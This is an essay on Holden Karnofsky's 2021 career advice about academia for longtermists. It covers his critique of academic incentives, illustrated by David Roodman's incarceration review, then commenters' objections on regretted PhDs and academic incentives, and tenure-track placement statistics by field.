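# Holden Karnofsky's "academia aptitude" for longtermist and AI-relevant careers

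## Karnofsky's view of academia and of career choice before the 2021 post

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities and recommends those that help the most people per dollar, and later headed Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In June 2021 he published a long post of career advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's money and time. He sorted careers by the kind of work a person can get good at and listed academia as one of nine kinds. The passage on academia is only a few hundred words long, but it reflects a disagreement about how to choose a career and an opinion of universities that Karnofsky had formed over a decade of needing research he could not find.

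Karnofsky came to research as someone who needed its results. After a degree in social studies at Harvard, he worked at a hedge fund. He recalled in Wiblin and Harris (2018), *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he and a colleague, Elie Hassenfeld, wanted to give money to charity but could not find out whether clean water, sanitation or bed nets did the most good per dollar. They started GiveWell in 2007 to answer that question. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell when Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who had billions of dollars to give away, came to them with much the same question. By 2018 it was giving between $100 million and $200 million a year to causes that included criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and the risks of advanced AI.

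Karnofsky wrote the 2021 post for longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Introducing him in The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Ezra Klein summarized the argument that if people who don't exist yet count morally, and there could be countless generations of them, then even slightly improving their chance to live is worth a great deal.

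### Paths and aptitudes

This audience usually got career advice from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit focused on high-impact work. Readers first picked the two to four global problems that seemed most pressing, then looked for careers that would address them. To help, 80,000 Hours offered a list of ten "priority paths", which were planned routes to particular roles, often on a particular cause. The staff knew that readers took such lists too literally, and warned on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the rankings were an aid to brainstorming and that people still had to weigh their circumstances and personal fit.

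There were few jobs at the end of these paths, however. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, a forum post by a contractor about to join 80,000 Hours full time, describes how hard it was to get work at effective altruist organisations and how frustrated many people had become. The contractor suspected that 80,000 Hours' material had made this worse, and argued that most people's best options were elsewhere.

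Karnofsky proposed that career choice start from the person's aptitudes. He used "aptitude" to mean a kind of work that someone can get good at in many different jobs and later apply to several causes. Besides academia, he listed building and running organisations, politics and bureaucracy, research on core longtermist questions, communication, entrepreneurship, community building, software engineering and information security.

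His main reason was that people can find out whether they are good at their current work far more easily than they can predict their future jobs. In an interview after the post came out, he said that most people's best guess about their job in ten years is wrong. They switch causes, the organisation they were aiming at stops hiring, or the most useful job turns out to be one that nobody had yet invented. He imagined two project managers, one hoping to end up at an effective altruist organisation and the other trying to learn whether project management suits them. Twenty years on, those organisations need no project managers, but an AI company has an odd job that calls for a good one. The first person's plan has failed, but the second could learn from colleagues within a year or so whether they were good at project management, and that knowledge is still useful.

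He also thought that how good someone is at a job usually matters more than which of these jobs it is, because demand for the very best people far exceeds demand for the merely competent. He offered this as an impression, without data. He did not present his scheme as a refutation of 80,000 Hours, and wrote that he had spent much less time on career choice than its staff had and that people should look at their options through several frameworks. The disagreement was also between allies, since Good Ventures, the foundation that Open Philanthropy advised, was 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

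Karnofsky acknowledged that academia fits awkwardly into his scheme. Academics commit to a field early and follow a fixed sequence of posts, so the aptitude is more or less a career path. Academia offers the quick feedback he wanted, since people in the field can tell newcomers how they are doing, but much less of the freedom to change direction.

### What academia does and what it leaves undone

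Three years before the post, Karnofsky had explained to the podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, how he thought about universities. In his job, when someone proposed a grant for intellectual work, he wanted to know which existing institution should already be doing it and why it wasn't. An outsider can more or less understand the incentives of companies, governments and think tanks. Academia was the default place for other work, on hard questions that matter to the world but that no client is demanding answers to.

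Karnofsky used to assume that academia, with so many clever people in so many fields, had a literature on everything. By 2018 he had a narrower view. He told Wiblin and Harris that academics, especially in the harder sciences, are mostly trying to produce something new that pushes the frontier of knowledge forward. He was glad that somebody did this, but thought a good deal of important work is difficult and intellectual without being new in that way. The example he knew best came from GiveWell. He had expected development economists to have compared bed nets, deworming pills, cash transfers and school programmes to see which helped most for the money, but he found very little work of this kind. One study might estimate the effect of deworming, and then few people or none would try to replicate it, because an academic gains more from a fresh insight than from confirming an old one.

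Karnofsky's explanation was partly historical. In his account, universities took their present shape when the most valuable work was looking for the next big insight. Now that insights and studies have accumulated, a government or donor often needs someone to review them, discard what is unsound and work out what the rest implies for a decision. "I don't think there's any home in academia to do that," he said.

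Wiblin objected that journals are full of small practical papers in nutrition and psychology, on questions like whether chocolate prevents cancer, which hardly advance the frontier of knowledge. Karnofsky granted that he was generalising, but replied that such work has low prestige and is badly funded and badly done as a result. Critical reviews that pick out the few studies worth reading from a thousand are rarer still. This is a fair answer, but it narrows his claim to the view that academics do some of this work less well than they could because they get little credit for it.

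### Roodman's review of prisons and crime

Karnofsky came to appreciate this point through Open Philanthropy's work on incarceration. Open Philanthropy was funding campaigns to reduce incarceration in the United States and wanted to check that this would not increase crime. David Roodman, a researcher there with a mathematics degree and no PhD, worked on the question for the equivalent of about one year full-time.

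Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reviewed about three dozen studies, all of them randomised experiments or "quasi-experiments", in which similar people received different punishments through some accident of the justice system. He obtained or rebuilt the data and computer code for eight of the studies. Seven of the eight had significant methodological problems, and in four cases the problems led him to reinterpret the result. Karnofsky said on the podcast that Roodman had found "fatal flaws" in about half of the best studies. That proportion fits the eight studies but not the full three dozen, most of which Roodman could not re-analyse, and "fatal" is stronger than Roodman's own wording.

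Journal referees would rarely catch flaws of this kind. Roodman went through several in Wiblin and Harris (2018), *If the US put fewer people in prison, would crime go up?*, a later episode of the same podcast. Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok had studied California's "Three Strikes" law, under which a third serious felony brought 25 years to life. They compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried twice for offences that could count as strikes but were convicted of a lesser offence in one of the trials. Those with two strikes were arrested less often after release, which looked like deterrence. When Roodman rebuilt the table comparing the two groups, he found that they differed in their number of earlier offences, so they may not have been comparable. The apparent effect was also confined to drug crimes.

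Another study, by Ilyana Kuziemko, used parole decisions in Georgia and found that prisoners who got out sooner were more likely to be back in prison within three years. Roodman noticed that parole itself could produce this pattern. Of two people with identical three-year sentences, one might serve all three years and leave without parole, while the other leaves after two and spends the third on parole, when a missed appointment or a failed drug test can mean prison again without a trial. In the three years after release, people in the second position will tend to return to prison more often, even if both groups behave the same way. Roodman's tests were consistent with this explanation but could not confirm it.

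Roodman summarised his conclusions for general readers in *Reasonable Doubt* (2017). He found that longer sentences deter hardly anyone. Imprisoning people prevents crime outside prison while they are inside. After California reduced its prison population in 2011, each person-year of imprisonment avoided was associated with about 6.7 more property crimes. But time in prison also tends to make people commit more crime after release, which roughly cancels the gain. His best estimate, which he called uncertain, was that cutting incarceration at the margins then relevant to American policy would have no net effect on crime outside prison. He also worked out a devil's-advocate reading in which prison does reduce crime. On that reading, using the highest available valuation of the harm from crime, the costs and benefits of releasing people were about equal, at some $92,000 per person-year each.

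The result suited Roodman's employer, Open Philanthropy, which worried both him and Karnofsky. Karnofsky asked him how he had chosen which studies to re-analyse. Roodman told Wiblin and Harris that he had no complete answer, and that he had been readier to scrutinise findings that challenged Open Philanthropy's priorities. He then asked other researchers for their data more systematically, but this yielded no further studies to re-analyse. The review is careful and open about its methods, but it is still one researcher's reading, and chance and the funder's interests helped determine which studies he examined most closely.

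Tabarrok, one of the people Roodman criticised, called the project "absolutely tremendous" in Marginal Revolution's *The Roodman Replication* (2017), although Roodman thought Tabarrok was probably not persuaded about Three Strikes. By February 2018, five months after the paper came out, Karnofsky said that many journals had rejected it, starting with the most prestigious. He thought the reason was taste, since Roodman had only shown what the existing evidence supports and had offered no new method for establishing causes or new insight into how criminals think.

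RePEc, an index of economics research, lists Roodman (2020), *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, as a preprint and gives no journal version, which supports the claim that no academic journal ever published it. The reasons for the rejections are less certain, because the only account of them comes from Karnofsky, who was Roodman's boss and admired the work. The editors may have had more mundane reasons, such as a manuscript of more than 130 pages. Roodman's own explanation of why academics rarely do this kind of work emphasized risk more than taste. A young economist who challenges senior people's papers can make enemies among those who hand out the good jobs. Roodman added that the world needs plenty of original research, and that perhaps the best minds should be doing it.

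### Forecasting AI

Karnofsky put the question of when "transformative AI" will arrive in the same category as Roodman's review. He meant AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and in 2018 he gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. The date matters a great deal to anyone planning for it, but he said that estimating it isn't creative work that advances the frontier of a field, so no academic field has much reason to take it on. He thought universities were equally ill-suited to asking whether a future breakthrough would be good or bad, because they exist to achieve the breakthrough.

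He had learned some of this from a mistake. In 2012 he publicly criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI risk organisation, partly because leading machine-learning researchers did not seem to share its worries. He took this to mean that a good counterargument existed somewhere. By 2018 he had concluded that building AI systems is a different activity from thinking about their future risks, and that experts in building them may never have given the risks much attention.

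Karnofsky still saw a role for universities. In the same interview he said he wanted a major academic field of technical research on preventing AI accidents, and he described building such a field as Open Philanthropy's core strategy on AI. Making AI systems pursue what people actually want is a technical problem that calls for new ideas, so by his account academics should be good at it. He thought academia fell short in judging evidence and forecasting.

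### Is the picture fair?

Later in 2018, a reader posted the passage on academia to LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and AI, and asked whether others recognised what it described. Several did. One commenter with a background in mathematics said that explaining and condensing existing results was badly needed and almost unrewarded, and regretted being unable to write a PhD thesis of that kind. Another, from the field of human-computer interaction, reported that only 3% of its papers were replications.

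The most substantial objection also came from mathematics. A commenter replied that tenure helps, that prominent mathematicians often spend years turning decades of progress into books, and that there are, if anything, too many of these books. Survey papers have their own journals and receive huge numbers of citations. Someone who worked at a technology research firm pointed out that such companies already review literatures and estimate timelines, paid by many clients who each want a small part of the answer.

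These replies seriously weaken the broad claim that academia has no place for synthesis, but they do less to weaken the narrower claim that Roodman's case supports. Someone writing a mathematical survey can generally assume that the theorems are true and concentrate on explaining them clearly. Roodman's contribution was to find out which published results held up, to the detriment of the people who had published them, and an appreciation of good exposition does not reward that work. Tenure also protects scholars only after the years that determine whether they will have an academic career. The commenter who defended the mathematicians conceded that graduate students are neither taught to do this work nor given much reason to try.

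## What the 2021 post says about an academic career

Karnofsky (2021), in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, described an academic career as picking a field fairly early, earning a PhD, moving on to further academic posts, trying to build an impressive list of publications and probably aiming for tenure, a permanent post that universities usually grant after a review some years into a professorship. Some employers outside universities also recruit from academia. He saw little need to explain how to follow this route and spent most of the section on what an academic could do for the long-run future.

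### Five ways of helping

The most direct way for an academic to help is to research longtermist questions. Elsewhere in the post, Karnofsky listed some: when transformative AI is likely to arrive, how large the various existential risks are (risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss), and which policies would reduce them. He suggested training in philosophy, mathematics, computer science or theoretical physics for the more conceptual questions, and in economics for the empirical ones. He wrote only that an academic "might" do such research, which is a significant hedge because three years earlier he had complained that no academic field had much reason to forecast AI.

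Academics can also raise the profile of longtermist ideas within their own field. Karnofsky saw this as communication with a specialised audience, and he advised would-be communicators to look for an audience they understand better than most longtermists do. For an academic, colleagues are the obvious choice. Academics may also get to advise policymakers and the public as experts, or to introduce students to important ideas, for instance by teaching a course on effective altruism and longtermism. He added that schoolteachers might have a lot of impact by doing the same for their pupils.

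The last way is to leave academia. Karnofsky's best example was AI, where someone with impressive early work, even from before they finish a PhD, can become a "scientist" at a private lab. Economists also have good options outside universities, including in policymaking. In these fields, a student who doesn't get tenure, or doesn't want it, may still have spent the time well.

He thought many fields could lead to opportunities like these, and he named several as particularly likely: AI; biology, epidemiology, public health and other fields relevant to biological risks; climate science; and economics and philosophy.

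Karnofsky seems to assume that people take a professor more seriously than they would take the same person without the title, which would help with advising governments, persuading colleagues and teaching. He never argues for this, and he does not discuss whether an economist keeps that authority when the subject is AI. He also doesn't mention supervising doctoral students, which is odd because training researchers is a large part of many professors' work, and his own organisation had more or less this benefit in mind when it funded one of the three academics he gave as examples.

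### Greaves, Russell and Esvelt

Karnofsky named Hilary Greaves, Stuart Russell and Kevin Esvelt without explaining his choice, but their careers make it fairly easy to guess.

Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute, which closed in July 2025. The institute described its mission as addressing unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good, and encouraging other academics to take them up. She is therefore an example of both doing research and spreading ideas within a field, which Karnofsky said the institute combined. Her papers include "The Case for Strong Longtermism", written with William MacAskill. Her successor wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that under her leadership the institute had created and expanded a community of philosophers and economists interested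 in this research.

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the clearest example of someone trying to change a field from inside. His Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) aims to reorient AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". He also reaches students and the public. According to the Bennett School's short biography, *Stuart Russell*, more than 1,500 universities use the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, and in 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures. Open Philanthropy hoped that funding his centre would bring more researchers into AI safety, and that a well-funded centre at a major university would give the subject a secure place within machine learning.

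Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, invented a form of "gene drive", which can spread a genetic change through a whole wild population. He and his colleagues described the technology publicly and called for safeguards before they tested it, according to *Dr Kevin M. Esvelt*, a profile from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. His laboratory also works on early warning of biological threats and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. hello.cv's profile *Kevin Esvelt* lists advising policymakers on catastrophic biological risks among the lab's projects, so he fits the role of expert adviser as well as researcher. Open Philanthropy also funded him, starting in 2019, according to Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

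None of the three is an example of moving to a private lab. They are also all eminent, so their careers show what top academics can do for longtermist goals but show very little about what an ordinary PhD leads to.

### Traditional standards first

In his one substantial piece of advice on academic careers, Karnofsky encouraged academics to put high weight on succeeding by a field's traditional standards, such as publications, academic posts and the opinion of senior colleagues. He wanted them to do this both when choosing a field and when choosing topics and projects within it, and he warned against optimising "too heavily" for direct relevance to longtermist goals early on. On this advice, a philosophy student who could write a strong thesis on the metaphysics of time or a weaker one on human extinction should lean towards metaphysics.

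He gave no reasons for this in the academia section, so they have to come from the rest of the post and from Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, an August 2021 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

One reason is that he thinks differences within an aptitude mostly outweigh differences between aptitudes. On the podcast, he said people usually can't predict the differences between causes and paths well enough to outweigh the differences in how good they will be at the work, or that the two are at least close.

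The argument needs some adjustment before it applies to the choice of a thesis topic. Writing about time takes much the same skills as writing about extinction, so the choice may not make a philosopher much better or worse at philosophy. It mainly affects how her field will regard her, so the case for the conventional topic depends on whether a good reputation in the field will give her more influence later.

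Karnofsky called the impact someone has per year at the start of a career a rounding error compared with what they can do once they are really good at something. It bothered him that people a year out of college were asking where they could do the most good that year.

He had made a similar argument anonymously in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2019), a collection of career advice, and acknowledged the passage as his in a footnote to the 2021 post. In the 2019 passage, he guessed that becoming world-class might take 30 to 80 good hours a week, 45 to 50 weeks a year, for at least five years and often ten to twenty, which is 6,750 to 80,000 hours in total. He thought that someone world-class at a job of no great importance was probably better placed than an "okay" AI safety researcher, because AI companies and governments want people who have reached the top of something. Such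 people also make friends with others like them and can interest them in doing good.

Karnofsky also doubted that a young person can tell what will be relevant. He said that if he had gone into AI at 23, he would have worked on approaches that turned out not to be very useful, rather than on deep learning, the method behind modern AI systems. Many of the best AI scientists he knew had been biologists or physicists and had caught up frighteningly fast. He would tell someone who could go into AI but loved statistics to do statistics, which might make them a better AI researcher eventually.

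These are reasonable arguments, but the evidence for them is thin. Karnofsky said he based his views mostly on looking at people who were doing great things and asking how they got there. This method misses people who did well by traditional standards but never found a use for it. Wiblin offered some counterexamples, including himself, of people who had taken jobs for their impact very early on and had done well. Karnofsky replied that they had also joined something small and growing that excited them, which is good for a career anyway, and that there is often no real distinction between the two approaches. He may be right, but if people who chose their jobs for impact also count as successes for his approach, it is hard to say what would count against it.

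Wiblin also worried that people who will never be exceptional at anything might give up a chance to be good at something important to be merely good at something unimportant. Karnofsky answered that his argument still holds at lower levels of ability, since being good beats being okay, and that the aptitudes on his list were all important ones. His second point is weaker for academia, which includes every subject from epidemiology to medieval law. It applies only to academics who stay fairly close to the fields he named.

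In some fields, researchers may be able to work on longtermist questions without giving up much academic success. The Global Priorities Institute's publications include articles in two leading journals, one in the *American Economic Review* on how to value the future and one in *Ethics* on existential risk.

Karnofsky wanted people to give some weight to relevance. He would tell someone with two exciting job offers, only one of them in AI, to take the AI job. He also advised against careers such as entertainment, where nearly everyone wants the job and employers can easily replace those who get it. The section on academia does not include a warning like this.

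Karnofsky also did not say when an academic's early career ends. He generally asked people whether they were still learning and growing. Once they were very good at their work, happy to continue and no longer improving much, he would start pressing them to work on AI. Tenure looks like a natural time for an academic to make that change, but it often comes more than a decade after the start of a PhD.

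Karnofsky suggested that people whose field never becomes relevant can still spread ideas among people who respect them, donate money, and stay ready to change jobs if someone turns out to need their skills. He admitted that this last part is hard, since it can mean a large pay cut and a loss of status. A tenured professor would also be giving up a job for life.

### How to tell whether it is going well

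For signs that a person is on track in academia, Karnofsky referred readers to his section on political and bureaucratic careers. There he suggested that readers ask how quickly and impressively their career is advancing by the institution's standards. More experienced people there can often tell them, and he advised getting to know some of them well enough to hear an honest answer. Having such relationships is itself a good sign. He also suggested asking how sustainable the life feels, because advancement in government depends heavily on how long people stay and how consistently they meet its explicit and implicit expectations.

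On the podcast he said that people in government can probably find out within a year, from peers and close connections, whether they are moving up or stalling. Four years later, 80,000 Hours included the exchange in *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), a compilation of career advice from past guests.

The test is less useful for academics than for government officials, because an academic's reputation is tied more closely to one field. A historian of medieval law can advance very fast without becoming better placed to help prevent pandemics. Karnofsky thought that an official who was advancing well had reasonably good odds of reaching some part of government that matters for the long-run future, and on the podcast he said that people in science and technology policy could move into AI without having worked on it before. He also gave rough times for judging progress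 in several other aptitudes, such as two to three years for communicators and a year of full-time effort for independent researchers, but none for academics.

Suppose a student is in the third year of an economics PhD. She has one paper under review at a good journal and another that two journals have rejected. Her supervisor considers her one of the best students in her year. A professor at another university, who has no reason to flatter her, thinks she will get an academic job, though perhaps not one with much time for research. She enjoys the work but dreads moving to a new city every couple of years. She also wants to write about how much governments should spend now to prevent disasters a century away, but her supervisor thinks that can wait.

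She is more or less on track by Karnofsky's test. She is advancing at a normal pace, and two senior people have given her candid and mostly favourable opinions. Her doubts about academic life are a warning sign, although a permanent post would remove their main cause. His advice supports her supervisor's view on the choice of topic, unless she can write the paper on disasters well enough to impress other economists.

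But she still doesn't know how good she needs to be. A teaching-heavy job would let her introduce students to longtermist ideas but might leave her with little standing among policymakers. The referees and hiring committees who will largely decide her career have barely seen her work. The test also doesn't compare academia with other careers, so knowing that she was on track as an academic wouldn't tell her whether to accept a job at an AI company or a government department.

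### Karnofsky's caveats

Karnofsky conceded in the post that academia is barely distinct from a career path. He went further on the podcast, saying that his framework has "nothing to add" for someone who wants to be a professor of economics. He said they should get an economics PhD and follow the same steps as everyone else. The post's section on academia does add a little, because it advises longtermists against choosing their field and thesis mainly for relevance, which some would otherwise do.

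Karnofsky ended the post by discouraging readers from "taking advice", by which he meant making a radically different decision because of what they thought someone else would want them to do. Giving career advice made him nervous even with people he knew well, and more so online, where he knew very little about his readers' situations. On the podcast, he guessed that the person making the choice has perhaps 99% of the relevant information. In the post, he also declined to rank the aptitudes by how much good a given level of success at each would do. He wrote that any ranking would be a wild guess and would depend on the current state of the world, which could change quickly.

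## Objections and replies: regretted PhDs, academic incentives and the odds of tenure

Most people who commented on Karnofsky's post liked it, but a few described cases where this kind of advice had gone badly. One reported that many longtermists regret their PhDs. Another thought that building skills had distracted them from what they wanted to achieve, a concern that applies to every aptitude in the post, not just academia. Academia also has well-known problems, since journals don't always reward the most useful research and most people with PhDs never become professors.

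### Regretted PhDs

Linch, a forum user, had shared the post with interns but found its emphasis on conventional success hard to reconcile with the experience of friends. Among the longtermists Linch knew, more than 60% of those with PhDs from top programmes regretted finishing their degrees, as did more than 80% of those with medical degrees.

Linch offered these numbers as anecdotes and suggested ways Karnofsky might still be right. Many of the friends did research on core longtermist questions, where conventional success may be a weaker sign of promise than elsewhere. Karnofsky might have had something much more impressive in mind than completing a PhD at a good university. Or the friends might be wrong to think the degree was a mistake.

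A student can't use a count like this to estimate how likely they are to regret a PhD. Linch didn't say how many people were counted or what qualified as regret, and one person's friends tend to live in the same city and hold similar opinions. Linch suspected that people outside the San Francisco Bay Area value doctorates more, and suggested that Max Daniel, another commenter, ask colleagues the same question. The count also has no comparison group, and some longtermists who dropped out of a PhD, or never started one, presumably regret that too. Still, when most of the people someone knows with a prestigious degree wish they hadn't finished it, the degree is probably not a safe default.

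The answers also depend on when people are asked. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (Powell, 2026) reported on a March 2025 survey of American biomedical PhD students and postdocs, taken while the government was tightening its policies on science funding and foreign students. Compared with how they remembered feeling six months earlier, 17% fewer were satisfied with or neutral about having pursued a PhD. Their degrees had hardly changed in that time, so the drop probably reflects their changed prospects.

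Karnofsky replied that he had never meant to recommend collecting impressive credentials. He was sceptical of advanced degrees unless someone was highly confident they wanted a career that required one. He valued conventional success as an early sign of fit, and for many aptitudes that meant things like raises, promotions and good relationships at work. In the post's section on government careers, he had warned that people can spend a long time in graduate school without learning much about the career they are preparing for.

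That warning applies less to future professors, because a PhD is the first stage of the job. His reply therefore doesn't change the advice in the academia section, but limits it to people who are already confident that they want to be academics. Few 22-year-olds have good grounds for such confidence. 80,000 Hours' *Academic research*, a career profile based on ten interviews with successful academics, suggests as a rough guide that graduates who are at least 80% confident that academia is their best option go straight on to further study. It suggests that those nearer 40% spend a year or two trying other things first, perhaps including a job as a research assistant.

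Daniel had praised the post for encouraging people to succeed by conventional metrics, but Linch's figures convinced him that he had put this badly. He cared whether people were learning a lot, working at the edge of their abilities and impressing those around them so much that nobody could easily name anyone better at some skill. A good PhD can offer all of this, but a student may also get a supervisor who mentors poorly, or spend years on tasks that are too easy or too narrow. Daniel thought the credential itself mattered much less, except in the few careers that require it, such as being a professor.

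This is a sensible correction to the general advice, but academia is the exception he named. A student who is learning fast but whose papers keep getting rejected is doing well by Daniel's test and badly by a hiring committee's. The committee's opinion counts if she wants to be a professor. Otherwise, Daniel's test is the better one, and she may conclude from it that she should leave.

### Building skills or aiming at the goal

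Another reader commented about six months after reading the post that it had been "probably net-negative" for their life plans. It had led them to think they could carry on much as before, with a slight focus on skills like research or communication. They now thought this was a bad plan, and that if many people adopted it, nobody was likely to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. They preferred to work out which skills the future needs and then learn those. They also found it suspicious when someone takes career advice seriously and ends up doing roughly what they had already planned.

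The same reader accepted that Karnofsky's approach might suit a community as a whole, since most people who take long shots fail and a community of failed founders isn't much use. But they wanted exceptional people to take more risks. The reader also suspected they had overcorrected and were now investing too little in their own long-term abilities.

The best defence of skill-building came from a commenter later in their career, who argued that much of what people learn at work is unrelated to the topic, such as how to communicate, plan their time, manage a boss and get things done. People who lack these skills often can't tell. A junior employee might conclude from a refusal that a colleague is unwilling to help, when a better request would have worked. A problem that looks hopeless now may seem to have four possible solutions after three more years of experience. The commenter thought that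 people's potential to contribute grows massively over their first five to ten years of work, and that they should consider moving to something more impactful once they stop learning.

I'm not aware of a way to settle this in general, but the defence fits an office job better than a PhD.

A doctoral student who works mostly alone on a thesis gets little practice managing people. An MIT graduate student who works on biological risks complained on the same forum that people who have just finished a PhD seem on average a little less "grown up" than people of the same age who spent those years in direct work. The critic's suspicion of convenient advice is also especially relevant to academia, where a student who already plans to write a thesis on metaphysics can read Karnofsky's advice on traditional standards as permission to change nothing.

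Linch doubted that slow preparation was the best way to become useful. Many successful early cryptocurrency traders were talented and willing to change their lives quickly when they saw the chance. During the pandemic, amateur forecasters often did better than established experts. Linch also had the impression that fairly junior people were doing much of the most important work in AI safety. On this view, people should practise short, intense periods of work on urgent problems instead of spending five to twenty years climbing a competitive profession. Linch acknowledged exceptions, such as the mRNA vaccines, which depended on expertise that takes years to build.

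Karnofsky agreed that people can succeed quickly when a field is new and neglected. But he expected many opportunities in a crisis to go to people who had spent years preparing, such as senior staff in government and AI companies, people who could run large projects, and people with a deep understanding of the major risks. Some professors would belong in the last group, but most of the others would have built their positions outside universities. His answer therefore supports patient skill-building more than it supports academia.

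### What journals reward

If journals prefer new findings, a young researcher who follows Karnofsky's advice on traditional standards will learn to produce them, and reviews like Roodman's will remain a job for outsiders.

80,000 Hours describes "publish or perish" as one of the biggest problems in academia. Universities promote people mainly for their publications, so researchers have strong reasons to publish often and to choose topics that are already popular. This favours incremental findings over deeper work. In psychology, the pressure to publish exciting results appears to have weakened research methods, and many of the field's most popular findings have failed to replicate.

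The MIT student also worried that academic incentives "will poison your brain". A student may plan to follow these incentives only for a while, but end up caring about prestige for its own sake. That would do much more harm than a few years spent on less important papers, because the researcher would no longer want to change direction when the chance came.

The usual answer is that freedom comes later. Most of the academics 80,000 Hours interviewed recommended first building expertise and a good publication record, which bring the jobs and funding that let people choose their own questions. Karnofsky's advice relies on a similar idea. But many people never reach that point, and those who do have spent a decade or more becoming expert in something else. Even then, they may not use their freedom to work on important problems. The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask colleagues what the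 most important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. He concluded that the average scientist spends almost all their time on problems they don't believe will be important. Hamming spent most of his career at Bell Labs, an industrial laboratory without a tenure race, so scientists evidently can neglect important problems even without that pressure.

A better answer, for those who can manage it, is to choose a supervisor whose group has a record of work on important problems, as 80,000 Hours recommends. A student there can write papers that are both useful and well regarded in the field. Students often inherit their thesis topic from a supervisor and then look for jobs in related areas, so this choice can shape a whole career. The profile says that anyone who can't find such a group may want to reconsider the PhD. 80,000 Hours puts more weight than Karnofsky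 did on doing relevant work early. It warns that people who publish only in areas far from their long-term interests may get pigeonholed, and recommends that they spend at least some time early on projects that could be extremely valuable.

Karnofsky's advice is also safer for mathematicians and social scientists, who can often apply their skills to a new problem, than for biologists, who tend to know one narrow area. An economist known for her work on labour markets, for example, can turn to catastrophic risk more easily than an expert on one family of proteins can turn to pandemic preparedness.

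Academia may also be no worse than the alternatives. A machine-learning PhD student at Berkeley, replying to the MIT student, had worked in finance and in industrial AI labs and found serious incentive problems in both. One financial firm paid its groups according to their profits divided by the riskiness of their strategies, so the groups swapped strategies with one another, which made each group look safer without changing the firm's overall position. By comparison, a PhD student with a relaxed supervisor has three to five years to work on almost anything, and then has to convince a panel of experts that the work was worth doing. The Berkeley student thought people should first decide what they want to do and then find a place that happens to reward it, but conceded that academia is probably the wrong place for work that falls between disciplines or distils existing research. Karnofsky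 held a similar view in 2018, so the incentives objection is strongest for the kind of work he most wanted done.

### The odds of a permanent post

The older figures in the 80,000 Hours profile are discouraging. In 2010, fewer than 15% of new American PhDs in science, engineering and health found tenure-track posts within three years of graduating. In the life sciences the figure was 7.6%. Only about 41% of students who started a PhD in computer science finished within ten years, compared with 52% in economics, 49% in philosophy and 78% in civil engineering.

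A low completion rate isn't always bad, because it can include people who leave a computer science PhD for a good research job, which Karnofsky would count as a success. Shortages of academic jobs also vary by field. *STEM crisis or STEM surplus?* (Xue and Larson, 2015) found too few American citizens with PhDs in nuclear and electrical engineering, but too many biology PhDs who hoped to become professors.

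More recent figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency that surveys people with American research doctorates in science, engineering and health. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions* gives the number who, in 2023, were less than ten years past their doctorate and had tenure or were on the tenure track. Dividing these numbers by the totals for all employed PhDs who graduated about as recently, from its *Survey of Doctorate Recipients* (2025), gives a rough share for each field.

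| Field of doctorate | Employed PhDs, up to 10 years out | Tenured or on the tenure track | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields surveyed | 313,500 | 42,750 | 14% |
| Social sciences, including economics | 35,150 | 10,250 | 29% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 13,600 | 3,050 | 22% |
| Computer and information sciences | 15,950 | 3,150 | 20% |
| Psychology | 31,050 | 4,300 | 14% |
| Biological, agricultural and environmental sciences | 78,500 | 7,450 | 9% |
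| Physical and earth sciences | 45,350 | 3,650 | 8% |

The totals include many people who never wanted to become professors, so these shares are not the odds for someone determined to become one. They also don't show whether things have changed since 2010, because the older figure covers only the first three years after graduation. The survey leaves out philosophy, one of the fields Karnofsky recommended. But the differences between fields are large enough to matter for his advice. A biologist who wants to work on pandemics is much less likely to end up on the tenure track than an economist, and should probably have a firmer plan for leaving academia.

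Where someone studies may also matter. 80,000 Hours cites a 2015 study of business, computer science and history, in which a quarter of institutions had trained between 71% and 86% of all tenure-track staff. From this it estimates that graduates of top universities have two to three times the average chance of an academic post. However, Dolan (2026), in *Women and underrepresented minorities have higher tenure-track placement rates*, reported that in political science, candidates' publications, research field and demographic identity predicted hiring much better than the prestige of their university. Both findings may hold, since famous departments could help their students publish more.

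### Does the warning come early enough?

Dolan's report is fairly favorable to Karnofsky's on-track test, because a student can count her publications before she finishes her PhD. 80,000 Hours also cites a study in which early publications were by far the best predictor of later ones.

"On track" can mean several things. In a field where most PhDs don't become professors, a student progressing at a normal pace may be on track to graduate but unlikely to get a permanent post. A supervisor who tells her she is doing well may be honest and mean only that she is on track to graduate. She would learn more by asking what happened to the last ten students who were about as good as she is.

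Finding a first job doesn't show whether a PhD will lead to a professorship either. According to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* (2026), 70% of people who got a science or engineering PhD in 2024 and answered the question already had a definite job or postdoc. A postdoc may lead to a professorship, or the person may learn a few years later that they won't get one.

In Japan, getting a permanent academic post can take most of a decade. 日本時事新聞's *博士修了の9.5年後、大学・研究機関の「任期なし」59％ 文科省研究所が追跡調査* (2026) reported on a government survey that follows people who finished doctorates in the 2012 academic year. Among those working in universities and public research institutes, 29.9% had permanent posts a year and a half after finishing. After nine and a half years the share was 59.0%, and about four in ten were still on fixed-term contracts. These percentages exclude people who had left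 the sector.

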